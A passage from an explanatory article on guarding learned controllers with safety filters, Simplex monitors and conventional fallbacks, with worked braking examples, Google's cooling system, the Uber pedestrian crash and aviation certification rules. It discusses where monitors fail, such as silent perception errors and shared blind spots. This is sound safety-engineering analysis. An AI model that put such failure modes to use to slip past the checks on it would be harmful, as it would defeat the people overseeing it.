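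Take a vehicle 20 m from a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by B = 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/2B metres to stop, so a suitable margin is

h = d − v²/2B,

where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 20 m, h reaches zero when v = √(2 × 5 × 20), or 14.1 m/s (51 km/h). The vehicle has to stay below that speed. Putting this h into the condition on dh/dt gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

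a ≤ B × (γh/v − 1).

The table shows the result at 20 m for γ = 1 per second, when the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Speed | Stopping distance | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 6.4 m | 13.6 m | +3.5 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 5.6 m | −2.7 m/s² | −2.7 m/s² |
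| 14.1 m/s | 20 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A smaller γ makes the filter act sooner. With γ = 0.5, a vehicle at 10 m/s would already have to brake at 2.5 m/s². Winther and Fredriksen object to checking a controller's output because a filter rejects any command that fails its check, even one cleverer than a conventional controller's. If the machine's state changes slowly enough, they would have a monitor watch the state and intervene at the last possible moment. That gives the learned controller more freedom but leaves less margin for a wrong measurement or a late response.

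As long as h is not negative, the filter never has to brake harder than 5 m/s², so the guarantee holds only if the brakes and tyres can deliver that much. Suppose a wet road reduces the available braking to 3 m/s² but the filter is still set for 5. The safe speed 20 m from the obstacle is then 11 m/s, but the filter allows 14 m/s. Even with the brakes fully on, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. A filter set for the wet road could have slowed the vehicle earlier, but no software could have stopped it within 20 m from 14 m/s. The filter is an added protection, but it depends on the physical properties of the vehicle.

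The monitor can also wait longer before braking if the motor is weaker. Suppose a Simplex monitor checks ten times a second and the motor can accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s². The vehicle could speed up and get closer before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the brakes at 13.4 m/s instead of 14.1 m/s. With a motor capable of 10 m/s², it would have to switch at 12.7 m/s.

Engineers can also place limits below the software. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a bottom layer of analogue or embedded circuits that clamp the actuators and limit thrust, regardless of the output of the AI software above them. The paper presents a concept, without a prototype. Such a circuit would still be an added protection, whereas fitting a smaller motor would build the limit into the design. For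 an AI agent that acts only through networks, the closest equivalent to a smaller motor is leaving out a network connection.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2018, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind announced that a learned system was controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, compared possible settings, and chose the ones it predicted would use the least energy. The data centre's own control system then checked those settings against limits before applying them. Operators could return to conventional control at any time. Google deliberately kept the learned system within a narrow range, even though this gave up some of the possible savings.

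Cooling suits this arrangement because temperatures change slowly and thermometers are simple. If a server hall warmed by one degree a minute without cooling, and the operators had set their limit ten degrees below the temperature at which heat harms equipment, the conventional system would have ten minutes to take over. For an arrangement with no separate safety function, Winther and Fredriksen's key question is whether the monitor can hand over before the process reaches an unsafe state.

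Limits on individual settings are not always enough, because the fans and pumps could all be within their permitted ranges and still together run too slowly to remove the heat. Operators therefore also need temperature limits and a fallback that responds to the temperature.

In 2022, Google and DeepMind reported that a related controller also cut energy use in live trials at two commercial facilities. They described keeping it within its constraints as one of the difficulties. The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control recommends much the same safeguards.

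### The dispute over what a monitor can perceive

Winther and Fredriksen argue that engineers spend too much effort on making AI itself safe. They would rather see engineers use AI safely, by relying on conventional equipment to protect against hazards. In their car example, AI can run the adaptive cruise control and warn of vehicles in the blind spot, because a separate function prevents collisions. That function can use radar or laser ranging (lidar) with simple rules. To keep the car in its lane, they suggest a cable under the road that sensors on the car can follow.

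In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, also want to rely on AI as little as possible, but they see a limit to this approach. They separate a machine's knowledge into a *local model* of what is around it and a *domain model* of how those things behave. Engineers can write the domain model, for example with equations for braking, but in many settings only machine learning can build a good enough local model. A monitor that relies on a learned local model may therefore miss a pedestrian even if it applies its equations perfectly.

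In Or's warehouse example, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, allowing for a quarter-second delay and a 20 cm margin. A pallet hides part of the aisle, so the robot can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor and should slow down. But if an out-of-date map shows the aisle as clear, the filter lets the robot continue without slowing. Because nothing crashes and no alarm sounds, Or calls this a silent failure.

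A filter can allow for known measurement errors by assuming the worst state consistent with its measurements. If the vehicle in the earlier example could measure its distance to the obstacle only to within 3 m, the filter would assume 17 m and limit the speed to 13 m/s. This method cannot account for an obstacle that the sensors have missed.

#### On a tank

Winther and Fredriksen are right about the water tank with the 6 kW element. Its trip does not need machine learning, and neither does a float switch that stops the heating when the water runs low. If the trip is set to 85 °C, water at that temperature would take another 44 minutes to boil at full power, so even a slow monitor has time to act. The fallback is to turn the element off.

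They also suggest keeping the old controller when adding a learned one. A monitor returns control to the old controller whenever the learned one makes a mistake, and the safety trip stays separate from both. Suppose the learned controller leaves the element on once a week, and the monitor and old controller correct 99 per cent of these mistakes. The trip then has to act about once every two years. With the fault rate and yearly test assumed earlier, the water boils roughly once in 400 years, compared with once a century without the monitor and old controller.

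Winther and Fredriksen call mistakes that the trip catches a reliability problem, not a safety problem. That is reasonable when the trip acts rarely, but not when it has to act every week.

#### On a street

A street is much harder. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead of a car that can brake at 5 m/s². The car can stop in time only if it is going 10 m/s (36 km/h) or less. At 14 m/s, even if a simple radar guard brakes at once, the car still hits the child at nearly 10 m/s. To do better, the guard would have to recognise that the van could be hiding somebody and slow the car beforehand, which would probably require machine learning. The alternative is to limit the speed by design. A delivery vehicle that cannot exceed 5 m/s can stop within 2.5 m, but few people would accept that as the top speed of a car.

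Forward collisions are also only part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which current automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

False alarms limit how sensitive a simple guard can be. If the guard checks for obstacles ten times a second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car brakes hard for no reason about every 28 hours of driving. On a motorway, that could cause the kind of crash the guard is supposed to prevent. A guard that can't distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block has to brake for both. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the learned driver then has to plan around the guard, avoiding safe manoeuvres that might set it off.

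The strongest evidence in their report that perception is the weak point is a crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the lidar classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. The software never correctly predicted her path.

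A car that can brake at 5 m/s² can stop for an object t seconds ahead if its speed is no more than 10t m/s. At 5.6 seconds the limit is 56 m/s, far above any normal road speed. At 1.2 seconds, when the classification last changed, it is 12 m/s. The brakes were therefore adequate for most of that time. A simpler guard that braked for any large object in the car's path, without classifying it, might have saved her. This supports Winther and Fredriksen's preference for simple rules, though only for obstacles that the sensors detect clearly and early.

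#### Two perception systems, or a simpler street

Engineers might add a second perception system with different sensors and training data. If each system missed one obstacle in 10,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can demonstrate this independence, because some scenes are inherently hard to interpret. If one obstacle in 100,000 were hard enough for both systems to miss, shared misses would be about a thousand times more frequent than the calculation assuming independence predicts.

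They therefore prefer several layers, as in a nuclear plant, where a limitation system steps in before an emergency shutdown is needed. In a car, diverse AI systems would handle perception, and a guard would check planned actions against their output. A conventional emergency system would back them up. The AI layers would not be reliable enough to guarantee safety, but they could keep the emergency system's abrupt stops rare enough for people to tolerate. The emergency system would still provide the guarantee, which would therefore cover only the dangers it can detect and handle.

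The most dependable solution is to simplify the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception. Winther and Fredriksen's cable under the road similarly lets a vehicle steer without such perception. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls an environment a closed world if it is fully mapped and modelled, and an open world if it may contain unfamiliar objects and behaviour. A conventional monitor is often sufficient in a closed world. However, restricting a system to a closed world makes it less flexible, and flexibility is the main reason for using a learned controller.

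### What a monitor earns in certification

Aviation's rules for flight software assume that engineers can trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, but a neural network's weights come from training data. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* in Aviation Week, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE concluded in a 2021 joint report that existing standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

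SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027. Many learned controllers are trained this way, so their makers may have to wait longest for guidance.

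The European regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

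EASA's general principle is that the effort spent on assurance should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. This favours monitors, because a monitor reduces how much the aircraft relies on the controller. EASA uses similar reasoning for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work, suggesting that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. It does not extend that exemption to onboard controllers.

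Existing practice already relaxes some requirements when parts are independent. SAE's ARP4754, the usual guideline for developing aircraft systems, grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts, the manufacturer may develop one to level A and the other to level C. A monitor and fallback at level A could therefore allow a learned controller at level C. Level C is less strict, but it still requires engineers to trace code to requirements, which remains an obstacle for a learned controller. F3269 goes further by accepting a function that nobody has assured.

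An independent monitor reduces the amount of testing a learned controller needs. Suppose a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a controller on its own would need three billion failure-free hours of testing to show this. With an independent monitor that fails on 1 demand in 10,000, the controller may fail once in 100,000 hours. Engineers could support that figure with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft could complete in a year by flying 3,000 hours each.

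The advantage disappears if the same conditions mislead both the controller and the monitor. If 1 per cent of the controller's failures came from scenes that also blinded the monitor, the pair would fail about once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the rule allows. A monitor that itself relies on image recognition would be even harder to justify. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 per cent, an excellent score on a well-known image test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that software standards expect of critical subsystems. One wrong label does not crash an aircraft, and newer models may score better, but even a tenfold improvement would leave the error rate five million times higher than one in a billion.

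Aviation companies want machine learning largely for tasks of that kind. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility and the prediction of optimal flight paths among the problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, or that machine learning can solve more efficiently. A conventional monitor can check a flight path against a terrain map, as on the F-16. If a network finds the runway through fog, however, the monitor needs another way to locate it. The radio beams of an instrument landing system would provide one, but only at airports that have such a system.
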